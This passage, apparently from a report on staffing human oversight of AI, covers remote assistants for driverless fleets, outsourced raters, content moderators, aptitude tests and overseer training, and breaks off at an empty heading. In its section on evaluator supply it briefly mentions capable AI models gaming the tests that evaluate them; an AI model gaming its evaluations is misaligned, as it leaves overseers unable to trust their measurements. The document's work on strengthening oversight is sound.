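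But the employer also profits when its vehicles appear to need little help. An assistant who owns shares in the company has a reason to worry about a serious crash, which could ruin it, but she might also be less willing to press a minor complaint that would delay an expansion. She isn't independent, because her pay and prospects depend on her employer. An in-house team therefore can't replace an outside auditor.

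Motional, whose assistants are based in Las Vegas, trains each one for about 60 days, so a company that expects demand to double in two months should already have hired the extra assistants. Aurora recruited some of its assistants from its former vehicle operators, who have commercial driving licences, but a company can do this only while it has such people to retrain. The replies from Waymo's six competitors give no headcounts, so they don't show whether a purely domestic team could support a fleet as large as Waymo's.

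### Waymo's split between the US and the Philippines

Waymo combines a domestic team based in Arizona and Michigan with an outsourced team in two Philippine cities. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, outside vendors help supervise the Philippine staff, and Waymo's own managers work with them on quality checks.

Waymo divides the work by difficulty. Its software matches each request with an available assistant who holds a certificate for that type of task. The easiest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, and a harder one is suggesting a path around an obstacle. The Event Response Team, Waymo's most senior assistants, all in the US, handles collisions, conversations with the police and towing. Specially trained members of this team can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, although Waymo says nobody has used this function outside training.

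Under this arrangement, if one centre has an outage, the others take over its work. Mid-afternoon in Manila is the middle of the night in the US, so people on a day shift can cover hours when American assistants would be tired. But the specialists form a smaller pool, so if a storm causes many collisions in one evening, Waymo can't ask the Philippine half of its workforce to help with them.

Because Waymo controls the software, it also has control over people on a vendor's payroll. When an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws her certificate and requires retraining before she can handle live requests again. The vendor presumably decides whether she keeps her job in the meantime.

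### Senator Markey's objections

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants overseas, and called the practice risky. It objected to the assistants' driving licences, the delay in communication and the possibility that foreign law might apply.

Waymo requires its Philippine assistants to hold a Philippine licence and trains them on local US road rules. Markey's office replies that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US exam, because road rules differ. The school bus incident fits this objection, since a driver who learned elsewhere might not know the American rule that drivers must stop for a bus with its stop sign extended. But Markey's office raises the assistant's licence only as an open question, so the incident doesn't show that a US licence would have prevented the mistake. Motional also has a few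 assistants without a US licence, because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

A comparison of error rates would be better evidence. Waymo logs every interaction and measures whether its assistants' answers are correct, so it could presumably compare its American and Philippine staff on the same type of request. If the error rates were similar, the licence would matter much less. Waymo's reply doesn't include this comparison.

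The objection about delay seems weaker. A message between a Waymo vehicle and an assistant typically takes 150 milliseconds if the assistant is in the US and 250 milliseconds if the assistant is in the Philippines. Waymo argues that physical distance matters less than the route through the network, and points out that its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office answers that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer. Both are right, but the difference adds only a fifth of a second to a round trip, and an assistant takes several seconds to answer. Information from Motional's vehicles takes 300 milliseconds to reach its centre in Las Vegas, which is longer than a message takes between Waymo's vehicles and the Philippines.

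The senator's office also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's assistants give advice while the car drives itself, and the office acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a maximum delay for such advice. Delay matters more for Tesla, whose assistants may drive the car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Tesla gave the senator no figures for its delay.

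Foreign jurisdiction is harder to deal with. Markey's office warns that overseas centres may fall under foreign law instead of US rules on cybersecurity and data protection. Waymo encrypts its connections, requires secure logins on company devices and bans personal electronics from the operations floor. These measures should help prevent data theft and account takeovers, but they don't determine which government can demand a vendor's records.

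Keeping the Event Response Team in the US helps only after something has gone wrong. If bad advice from Manila led to a crash, American specialists would handle the scene, but the person who gave it would be abroad and might work for another company. A deployer that wants an overseas centre should therefore specify in the contract how investigators will reach the staff and their records.

### Outsourced raters of AI answers

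AI developers outsource much of the work of rating chatbot answers, sometimes through several layers of companies. For example, GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, supplies raters for Google products. It employs some of them directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Raters who do similar work can therefore have different employers and different rights to time off.

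The report combines a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the US with 15 interviews. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and had typically been there for about a year. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. The median hourly wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors.

Unpaid waiting lowers workers' effective hourly pay. About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid for this time. Someone who earned the median wage for 29 hours and waited another eight without pay would average about $11.80 an hour.

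The union and its partner recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The report also gives some inconsistent percentages, such as both 19% and 23% for the share of independent contractors. The survey is good evidence that these conditions exist, but it doesn't reliably measure how common they are.

Several of the complaints concern the quality of the checking as well as working conditions. About a quarter of respondents said they were not paid for training, and 53% were not paid for the tests that qualified them for work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier (a platform run by the data company Scale AI) and its competitors. It found that Outlier's contractors were mostly not paid for training and meetings. Leaving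 training unpaid saves a vendor money, but it gives workers a reason to finish the training as fast as they can.

Only 14% of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey found the standards for remaining in good standing completely clear. Many respondents also had a target time for each task, and over half of those who did said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater reported having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, with no pay for going over. A rater who watched the whole video would be working almost entirely unpaid, so under these terms the client mostly gets quick guesses.

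According to the report, Google also stopped encouraging raters to pass answers beyond their knowledge to someone with more expertise. From late 2024 it encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who knows nothing about medicine could then follow her instructions and approve the style of an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, and the client may still count the answer as checked.

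Raters also have little protection if they disagree with their instructions. Some vendors use automated systems to flag and suspend workers. Almost a third of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. One Outlier contractor lost three months of work and got it back only because a manager intervened. People in this position will probably try to give the verdict they think the system will accept, which makes them worse overseers.

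### Freelance experts hired through brokers

Some ratings require a lawyer, a programmer or an investment banker. Brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier find these people, usually test them in an automated interview, and give them tasks for an AI developer through an online platform. The developer gets expertise without hiring anyone permanently.

The market is growing quickly. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million to about $2 billion in the four months to June 2026. Headcount may not have grown as fast as revenue, but an in-house team probably couldn't grow at that speed. Bianet describes the best of this work as lucrative, but not all freelancers earn expert fees. The median for independent contractors in the union's survey was $20.50.

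Hiring experts does not guarantee that the client will use their expertise. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a company had recruited specialists in areas of biology and then, except on one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A business specialist said that a non-specialist had marked down his answer, and that managers told him to raise his average by completing more tasks because an appeal would take too much effort. A deployer that pays for specialists should check that difficult cases reach them and that a less qualified reviewer can't simply overrule them.

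Brokers can add workers quickly because they promise them so little. A communications specialist interviewed by Bianet saw the number of workers on her project triple while the client cut the time allowed for each task. She went from billing 20 hours a week to billing three hours in total over her last two weeks. Another contractor had spent two years on a team of 30 for the Russian company Yandex when the whole team learned by email that the project was over.

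An AI developer that has finished collecting ratings may not mind losing a team like that. But a hospital or bank overseeing a system still in use would lose the people who remember last year's failures, and their replacements would have to rediscover the system's weaknesses.

Brokers also create legal and security risks. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, misclassified workers as contractors and not paid them for time in queues. The same month, Mercor faced class actions after a breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Those screenshots might also show clients' confidential material. Freelancers working from home can hand their tasks to a chatbot, in which case the client doesn't get the human oversight it paid for.

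### Content moderators and the limits of a headcount

Content moderation is the largest well-documented example of human review alongside automated decisions. It shows that a workforce can shrink quickly, and that total headcount is a poor measure of the expertise that remains.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular figures on their moderators. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported 6,354 moderators in the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report on the first half of 2026, a fall of about 40%. The fall took place before 2026, since the latest figure is 64 higher than the one in the previous report. Social Media Today also found that Meta cut its EU moderators by almost a quarter, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in a later report.

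Software already makes most of the removals. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review. But that percentage covers only what TikTok removed, not the harmful posts that the software missed, so it doesn't show that the platforms no longer need most of the people they cut.

Facebook's figures show why an overall percentage can mislead. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automated systems made 81% of removals of ordinary content in the EU in the first half of 2025. The share varied enormously between types of content:

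| Type of content | Items removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Spam makes up almost half of the removals and pushes up the average. Bullying and incitement together account for under 9% of all removals but about 40% of those that weren't automatic. In these cases, a reviewer may need to understand a joke, a local insult or a veiled threat. A platform could therefore automate most of its removals and still need many people who speak the right languages.

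A total headcount doesn't show whether a platform has moderators for each language. TikTok's report for the first half of 2024 listed six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also covered Serbian posts. It listed none for Maltese or Irish. Euronews (2024) noted that TikTok still claimed to cover at least one official language of every EU country, which it could do because English is an official language in both Malta and Ireland. At 5.6 employees per seat, six people are just enough to keep one Estonian speaker on duty day and night. Losing two of them would leave gaps in the schedule but barely change the EU total.

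In that report, TikTok's numbers of English, French and German moderators fell, but its total rose slightly because it added people who weren't assigned to a language. A deployer that outsources review should therefore write minimum numbers for each language or specialism into the contract. If the contract set only a total, the contractor could replace people who have scarce skills with cheaper ones.

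Companies' own figures also need checking. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight large platforms' reports on the second half of 2025 and found data problems at all of them. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The study's main analyses didn't cover staffing, but it cites earlier research on Facebook, Instagram and X. All three reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but their records of individual decisions in an EU database didn't describe those decisions as fully automated. The platforms' automation percentages may therefore be less exact than they look.

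### Sharing a centre between deployers

A small deployer may not have enough work for a round-the-clock team. Suppose ten regional hospitals use the same AI tool to schedule and route patient transport, and each gets six requests for human help an hour, at five minutes each. If each hospital kept two people on duty, requests would wait 20 seconds on average. That takes 20 seats, or 112 employees across the ten hospitals. On the same queueing formula as before, a shared centre with eight seats and 45 employees would bring the average wait down to about 17 seconds. (The request figures are invented.)

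The centre would also see problems that no single hospital could recognise. If ten hospitals had one failure each, each hospital would see its own as bad luck, but someone who handled all ten might notice that the failures followed the same software update.

The savings shrink if each hospital has its own rules and computer system, because fewer overseers can then answer any given request. The hospitals must also agree in advance whose request comes first when a fault in the tool affects all of them at once.

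Authority is another likely weakness. The centre's operator can dismiss an overseer, while an unhappy hospital can usually only complain or leave. An overseer may also see that the tool is unsafe at one hospital but have no right to switch it off there. The contract would have to give her that right, or name someone at each hospital whom she can reach at any hour to do it. Under the AI Act, each deployer would still have to ensure that the people overseeing its high-risk system were competent, trained and supported.

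### Choosing a model, or a combination

A deployer can combine these models, as Waymo does. It can sensibly start by deciding who will handle the most difficult cases and who can stop the system, and employing those people directly. Routine requests can go to an outside or shared centre, provided its staff can escalate a case without losing pay for the time it takes. Freelancers are better suited to temporary work, such as testing a new version before release, than to watching a system every day. Independent auditing needs separate arrangements under every model.

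| Model | How work arrives | Who can dismiss the overseer | Speed of growth | Expertise | Typical failure | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own professionals | Through their normal worklist | The deployer | Slow; limited by the supply of qualified people | Deep, with local knowledge | The main job crowds out checking | Only a practitioner would recognise an error |
| Dedicated in-house team | Software assigns requests from a queue | The deployer | Moderate; weeks or months of hiring and training | Strong on one system | Staff hesitate to report problems that would hurt the company | Mistakes are costly and the work is steady |
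| Outsourced centre | From the client's queue, through a vendor | The vendor; the client can often block access | Fast | Broad for routine work; scarce languages and specialisms are at risk | Speed targets and layers of contractors weaken checks and reporting | Tasks are simple, numerous and easy to audit |
| Freelance experts through a broker | Through an online platform, task by task | The broker or client, often without notice | Very fast, and shrinks just as fast | Wide, if the tasks actually use it | Experienced people leave, and unpaid time encourages rushing | The need is specialised and temporary |
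| Shared centre | From several deployers into one pool | The centre's operator | Slow to set up, then quick to add clients | Good on a common tool, weaker on local practice | Clients compete for help in a crisis, and nobody on duty may have authority to stop the system | Several small deployers use similar systems and need cover day and night |

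## Recruiting and selecting overseers

The obvious candidates for overseers are people who already do the work that the AI system does or assists with. They are often scarce, and people who are good at a job aren't necessarily good at catching a machine's mistakes in it.

### The errors an overseer has to catch

A sensible way to choose overseers is to list the errors the system is likely to make and ask what a person would need to notice each one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) distinguishes inaccurate outputs, such as a wrong classification, from unfair ones. Detecting them can require different skills. A radiologist can recognise a missed bleed from a single scan. But if a hiring tool marks down women, each rejection may look plausible on its own, and an overseer would notice the pattern only by comparing many applicants.

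Some errors are visible only to someone who knows the field, such as a small bleed on blurred images. Others are typical of AI systems. A tool may become less accurate after a software update, or a chatbot may invent a source that looks real. Someone who knows these patterns can look for them without being able to do the task herself. Anyone could understand a third kind of error once it was pointed out, such as failing to detect a cyclist half hidden behind a van, but these errors are hard to spot in time, so aptitude may matter more than knowledge.

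Gaube and colleagues add willingness to the list. Whether an overseer intervenes depends partly on how much risk she tolerates and how responsible she feels for the outcome. A reviewer who notices every fault but is reluctant to object is of little use, and a knowledge test won't detect that reluctance.

### Domain experts or oversight specialists

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes two kinds of recruit. Domain experts, such as doctors and judges, can tell whether an output is right. Oversight specialists have training in detecting AI failures but no expertise in the task.

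The case for domain experts is strongest where an output can look normal and still be wrong. An oversight specialist who has never read a head scan may know that the tool is less reliable on blurred images, but she can't tell whether a particular one shows a bleed. She can only pass it to a radiologist, and if she does that with every blurred scan, she saves the radiologists very little work.

Domain experts may be inclined to do the AI's task themselves, which is a problem when recruiting them as overseers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which domain experts were asked to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. In every group, participants were drawn to grading the tests themselves. Most began by planning to mark every test by hand and compare their grade with the AI's, which is thorough but saves no labour.

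To improve the checking, the participants then suggested learning the system's strengths and weaknesses and reviewing only the tests where it was likely to fail, such as those with zero marks, full marks or unusual answers. One group wanted to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed by giving them too few points. These approaches combine an oversight specialist's methods with an expert's knowledge of what a good answer looks like. The workshops suggest that experts need to learn oversight as a separate job, although they don't show whether the proposed approaches caught more errors.

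Experts can also be fooled. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, cites a study in which ten expert reviewers judged deliberately deceptive reports about cyber threats to be genuine as often as authentic ones. A study this small is weak evidence about experts in general, but it is a good reason not to treat a professional title as proof of accuracy. According to the survey, nobody has established how familiar with language models a person must be to oversee one meaningfully, so any minimum qualification an employer sets today is a guess.

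A large organisation can avoid much of the dispute by having experts handle real-time oversight and specialists handle systemic oversight. It still has to choose between them for front-line review, where there are often more outputs than the available experts can review.

A mixed team is worth paying for if its members catch different errors. Suppose a radiologist catches 70 out of 100 known errors and a specialist catches 50. The specialist adds nothing if all 50 are among the radiologist's 70, but if 20 of them are errors the radiologist missed, the pair catches 90. A deployer can measure the overlap before it hires a whole team by giving a few people of each kind a mix of errors and correct outputs from a pilot project. It would also have to count false alarms.

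### Aptitude tests for airport screeners

Airport security provides better evidence than AI oversight about what predicts whether people detect problems. Screeners look at an X-ray image of each bag for a few seconds and decide whether it contains a prohibited item. Like many overseers, they search for rare problems among many harmless cases.

Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer (2005), in *Aviation Security Screeners*, distinguish between knowing which items are forbidden and what they look like on an X-ray (visual knowledge) and being able to recognise an object when it is rotated, covered by other things or in a crowded bag (visual ability). Training improves knowledge a great deal but ability only partly, so an employer would do well to select screeners for ability and teach them the knowledge.

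The X-Ray Object Recognition Test measures this ability in people who have never worked as screeners. It has 256 black-and-white images of bags, half of which contain a gun or a knife. The test uses these weapons because applicants already know what they look like. The eight guns and eight knives appear in easy and difficult views, in fuller and emptier bags, and with more or less covering them. Each image appears for four seconds, and the applicant decides whether the bag is safe.

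Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger examined in 2006 whether using this test in hiring led to better screeners. They compared 101 screeners whom an employer had selected partly on their test results with 453 whom it had hired under the old procedure. Both groups had passed a colour-blindness test, an English test and an interview. The comparison used a separate test of 160 bags containing all kinds of prohibited items, scored on a combination of hits and false alarms. The screeners selected with the new test did significantly better after about a year on the job.

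The size of the advantage is less certain. Before adjustment, the difference between the groups accounts for about 28% of the variation in scores (calculated from the published test statistic). After adjustment for age and work experience, the selection method accounts for about 7% of the variation they leave unexplained (effect size 0.07). That is still a useful gain for a test that takes less than an hour, but most of the raw difference overlaps with age and experience.

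Even the smaller figure needs some caution, because applicants were not randomly assigned to the two procedures. The newly selected screeners were 35 years old on average and had about one year's experience, while the others averaged 49 and had between 2 and 26 years. The two groups barely overlapped in experience, so the adjustment depends on the statistical model being right. It also did not account for the difference in sex between the groups (70% men against 31%).

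Airport software can project fictional threats into images of real passengers' bags to measure how well screeners detect them during normal work. Among 86 working screeners, with data covering 17 months, scores on the recognition test also correlated with this on-the-job measure (0.41). Scores on a multiple-choice questionnaire about airport security rules correlated only weakly with the recognition test (0.27), so knowing the regulations seems to be a largely separate skill.

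A correlation of 0.41 means that the test accounts for about 17% of the differences in performance, which is enough to matter if there are plenty of applicants. Suppose that the same correlation holds for applicants and that scores follow a normal curve. If an employer hires the top fifth on the test, about 73% of its recruits will perform better than the average applicant would have, compared with 50% if it chose at random. The average recruit's performance will be 0.57 standard deviations above the average applicant's. If the employer has to hire four out of every five applicants, this gain falls to 0.14 standard deviations.

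Most of the evidence also comes from the test's developers and people close to them. CASRA, a Swiss security research centre, offered employers a free trial of the test in a newsletter that cited Schwaninger's work to support it (CASRA, 2012). CASRA (2020) repeats that screeners selected with the test do better on the job, and describes research on whether similar abilities matter for screening checked luggage. An independent trial with random assignment would be much more convincing.

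It is unclear how far these results apply to AI oversight. They probably apply best to jobs where people look for objects in cluttered images. Someone who is good at spotting knives in suitcases may not be good at spotting a false claim in a legal summary. To select people for checking legal summaries, an employer would need a work-sample test made up of real outputs, some with known errors.

Such a test has to be fairly long. If a candidate's true hit rate is 80% and the test contains 20 errors, her measured rate could easily be between about 60% and 95%. With 128 errors, the number of threats in the X-ray test, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way. Viewing 256 X-ray images takes only 17 minutes, but reviewing 256 AI outputs at 3 minutes each would take almost 13 hours. Most employers will have to use a shorter test, which can screen out very weak candidates but can't reliably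 rank the good ones.

### How hiring and lending professionals handled biased advice

An overseer's ability to detect errors doesn't help much if she shares the system's bias or has other biases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this on 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

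The experiment began with 528 members of the public, who played applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. As a stand-in for creditworthiness, they also played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple, and chose how much to repay.

The researchers used this data to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

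Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from the fair AI, and a third from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that the system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

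The professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one, despite the warning. Without AI advice, they tended to favour women and Germans. Advice from the fair AI removed the preference for women but didn't reduce the nationality bias. With the generic AI, their choices shifted against women and Italians. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

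The professionals did not follow the AI blindly. Even when its overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The professionals' scepticism therefore kept them from benefiting from the AI's accuracy, but its bias still affected their choices.

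Before making any choices, the participants had said which types of applicant they favoured, and Germans tended to prefer Germans while Italians preferred Italians. These preferences also predicted their choices, and did so equally well whether they had fair advice, discriminatory advice or none. So overseeing an AI neither strengthened nor weakened the effect of their biases.

This suggests that an employer could measure a candidate's bias before she sees the AI system, for example by giving her pairs of applications that differ only in gender or nationality. Candidates who guess the purpose will probably show less bias than usual. Germans and Italians on the same team might also offset some of each other's home bias, but the experiment didn't test teams, and this wouldn't help applicants from other countries.

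In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals said that they represented their employer's perspective, and they showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. An organisation that recruits overseers for loyalty and fit may select people who will go along with discrimination if it appears to serve the company.

The results have several limitations. Adding up numbers is not much like most jobs, so the participants had little chance to use their professional knowledge. They earned money for picking high performers rather than for being fair, and the generic AI was the more accurate predictor in the researchers' own checks (about 91% against 85%, without a separate test set). Most importantly for the choice between experts and specialists, all the participants came from human resources or finance. The experiment therefore shows that experience in the field didn't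 protect against biased advice, but not whether trained oversight specialists would have done better.

### Entry checks for remote assistants

The companies that run self-driving vehicles select their remote assistants mostly by ruling people out. The table lists the main checks they described in their replies to Senator Markey, though they may use others they didn't mention.

| Company | Driving history | Other screening | Skills and experience |
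|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence, at least five years of driving history, clean record | Drug and alcohol test | Focus, attention to detail, communication |
| May Mobility | Valid US licence, record check | Criminal record and sex-offender checks | Remote operations experience; prefers a relevant degree and experience with self-driving vehicles |
| Motional | Not described | Background check | Not described |
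| Nuro | US licence, clean record | Regular drug tests | Not described |
| Tesla | US licence held for at least three years, clean record | Criminal record check, drug test | Prefers ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience |
| Waymo | Licence, five years with a clean record | Criminal record check, drug test | Colour-blindness and spatial recognition tests; upper-intermediate English for staff in the Philippines |
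| Zoox | Valid licence, record check | Background check, drug test | Must demonstrate computer and communication skills |

None of the replies includes evidence that these checks predict who will give good advice to a vehicle. Operators still have good reasons to exclude people with serious driving offences, and the public would rightly be angry if an operator hired them. But a clean licence mainly shows that someone hasn't been caught driving badly, and most assistants will never drive the vehicle. They have to understand an unfamiliar scene through cameras within seconds, and a careful driver might be quite bad at that.

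The spatial recognition test that Waymo uses seems closer to the actual task. The X-ray results give it some indirect support, since both jobs require people to interpret objects in images. However, Waymo doesn't say which test it uses, what score an applicant needs or how many fail.

Waymo could fairly easily check whether the test works by comparing assistants' accuracy with their scores when hired. The comparison would probably understate the test's value, because Waymo can't see how rejected applicants would have performed, and the scores of those it hired may vary too little to explain who does well. The company could get a better estimate by admitting some applicants from just below the pass mark to training and requiring them to pass the usual certification exams before handling live requests.

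### Automated interviews

The brokers that supply AI developers with freelance raters have far more applicants than their staff could interview. According to Bianet, an AI avatar runs a video assessment of each applicant. The software rates the technical depth of their answers and analyses their speech, including filler words and words per minute. The avatars are designed to assess how logically a person thinks from cadence, enunciation and pacing.

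Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its applicants worldwide. This rate depends on how many people apply for the available places and doesn't measure whether the interview picks the right ones, since a lottery could have the same rate. People with PhDs and experienced AI workers have complained online that they can see no pattern in who gets work. A poor test would lead to such complaints, but so would a good one if Mercor didn't explain its decisions.

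Selectivity can't make up for a weak test. Suppose that the interview's correlation with later performance is only 0.1. Hiring the top 1% would then produce recruits who are about 0.27 standard deviations better than the average applicant. That is less than half the gain from hiring the top fifth with a test as good as the one for airport screeners. (The 0.1 is invented, since Bianet reports no validity figures for these interviews.)

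Judging applicants' reasoning by how they talk seems particularly doubtful for this work. Raters mostly read and write, so a pause before an answer has little to do with the job. An excellent reviewer could lose marks because she has a stutter or is speaking her third language. Applicants also trade advice on how to pass, so scores may increasingly reflect how well they prepared for the interview.

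Brokers' stated requirements vary with the type of work. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes Mercor's search for experts in fields ranging from psychiatry to chess. For the "generalists" who look for errors in AI search results, the requirements include strong writing and reasoning and a "quality-obsessed mindset". A broker would have more trouble judging that mindset by video than checking a medical licence. A paid trial on outputs with known errors would more directly measure whether someone cares about quality.

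### How many suitable people there are

Tests help an employer choose among applicants, but some kinds of overseer are in short supply. The air traffic control workforce, for example, grows slowly because recruits need classroom training and then have to qualify on live traffic at a particular facility, which usually takes years, and a substantial share never qualify.

The 25-seat control room in the earlier example needed 140 employees. Suppose, for illustration, that its overseers needed three years of training, that 60% of recruits qualified, and that a tenth of qualified staff left each year. The control room would have to take on about 23 recruits a year to stay the same size. To double its workforce, it would need another 233 recruits, none of whom could work alone until they had finished their three years of training. If it accepted one applicant in five, it would need nearly 1,200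 applicants to fill those places.

Better selection can shorten this queue somewhat. If an aptitude test raised the share of recruits who qualify from 60% to 75%, the same expansion would take 187 recruits instead of 233, which would save a lot of instructors' time. Each recruit's training would still take just as long. A company that can copy an AI system to a thousand new sites in an afternoon may therefore have to wait years for enough overseers, or run the system with too few.

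AI developers also recruit from the professions that deployers depend on. They want air traffic controllers and doctors, among others, to train their models, according to CBS News. Mercor says its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average, and one listing offers up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry. Most recruits probably do this work alongside their main job, so the loss to hospitals and control towers may be small so far. But a hospital that wants a psychiatrist to check a chatbot one afternoon a week now has to compete with AI developers for the psychiatrist's time.

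Even fewer people can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Evaluators need to understand how the models work and how to design tests that a capable model can't easily game, and for some risks they also need a background in biology or computer security. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, grew from 8 staff to about 30 during 2026. Even if all of them were evaluators, it could place only five at each of six AI companies. METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, look for people with similar skills, as do the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office.

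Evaluation organisations and AI developers recruit from the same pool of evaluators. Evaluation organisations don't increase the total number of evaluators by hiring from each other, and outside oversight loses a person whenever a developer hires one. The supply grows only if organisations recruit people from neighbouring fields, such as software testing, security research or experimental psychology, and select them for their ability to find faults rather than for AI experience, which few of them will have.

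## Training, certifying and keeping up skills

A new overseer who is good at spotting errors still has to learn how her particular system fails. Before relying on her decisions, the deployer also needs proof that she can catch those failures.

### A training sequence

A reasonable course for a front-line reviewer looks like this:

1. She learns what the system does, where it is unreliable and how it has failed before.
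2. She practises on old cases with known answers, some wrong and some right, and finds out after each one whether she judged it correctly.
3. She watches an experienced overseer, then handles live cases while a supervisor checks her decisions.
4. She takes a test on new cases, with a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate.
5. Someone who has seen her work signs her off for specific tasks.
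6. She retakes the test at fixed intervals, and whenever the system changes substantially.

The second step is the easiest to skimp on and probably the most valuable. In live work, reviewers often never find out about the errors they miss, so they can repeat the same mistake for years and think they are doing well.

According to Tesla's reply to Senator Markey, its remote assistants train in a classroom and behind the wheel to read a vehicle's status data and choose the right command for each situation. A team lead evaluates them after this training and again after they work through simulations of real cases. Those who reach the passing score are approved to handle live requests.

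Aurora's course, as Interiano describes it, combines coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, hands-on training and skill assessments. Every assistant must also complete training on managing fatigue. When an assistant makes a mistake on the job, Aurora investigates how it happened and may change its software or procedures. This seems wise, because more training is unlikely to fix the problem if several well-trained people misread the same screen.

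Other operators described parts of their training in replies to Markey. May Mobility's trainees advise live vehicles on closed roads before doing so on public roads, and the company turns badly handled sessions into simulations for later training. Waymo trains its assistants with recordings of real events and requires all of them to recertify every six months. Zoox adds training when it updates its tools or expands its service area, which matters because a certificate earned on last year's software may be weak evidence of skill with this year's.

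None of these companies disclosed its pass mark, how many trainees fail, or whether test scores predict accuracy on live requests. A short test is as unreliable for certifying trainees as it is for hiring. Suppose a company requires trainees to catch at least 16 of the 20 errors in a test, or 80%. A trainee who catches only 70% of errors on average will pass about 24% of the time, or 42% if she may retake the test once. With 60 errors and the same 80% pass mark, her chance of passing on a single attempt falls to about 6%.

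### Practising on the machine's failures

The best-known experiment on this kind of training is *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). Twenty-four participants ran a simulated process-control plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The experiment compared participants who knew only that the aid could be wrong with those who had also experienced some of its failures during training, and the aid later gave a false diagnosis.

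Participants who had experienced failures checked more of the information they needed to verify the aid's advice, but the training did not reliably stop people from following the false diagnosis. The experiment had only 24 participants and could easily have missed a real reduction in these errors, so it doesn't show that the training failed to reduce them. More checking and fewer mistakes are separate outcomes, and a company should measure both.

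Overseers who train on a system that makes no mistakes may learn to trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

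Every radiologist began with the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much that start contributed to the damage. The result is still a concern for any deployer whose demonstrations use only cases the tool gets right. It also suggests that years of professional experience only partly substitute for practice at disagreeing with a machine.

In 2008, Koller, Hardmeier, Michel and Schwaninger reported that regular training with X-Ray Tutor greatly improved working airport screeners' ability to detect prohibited items, including items they had not practised on but that looked similar to those they had. The program, which Schwaninger's group developed, adapts to each screener's weaknesses.

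In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley and colleagues had volunteers search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. The volunteers became faster and more accurate with practice. Eye-tracking showed that they had become better at recognising a knife when they looked at it, but not at scanning the bag. Their performance dropped when the experimenters introduced unfamiliar knives.

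If AI oversight works the same way, a reviewer who has practised on invented legal citations will become good at spotting them, but perhaps no better at spotting a real case that the system has misdescribed. The deployer therefore needs a broad and growing collection of practice errors. The best source is usually its own overrides and incident reports, which record errors the system has actually made.

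### The trial of AI-trained physicians

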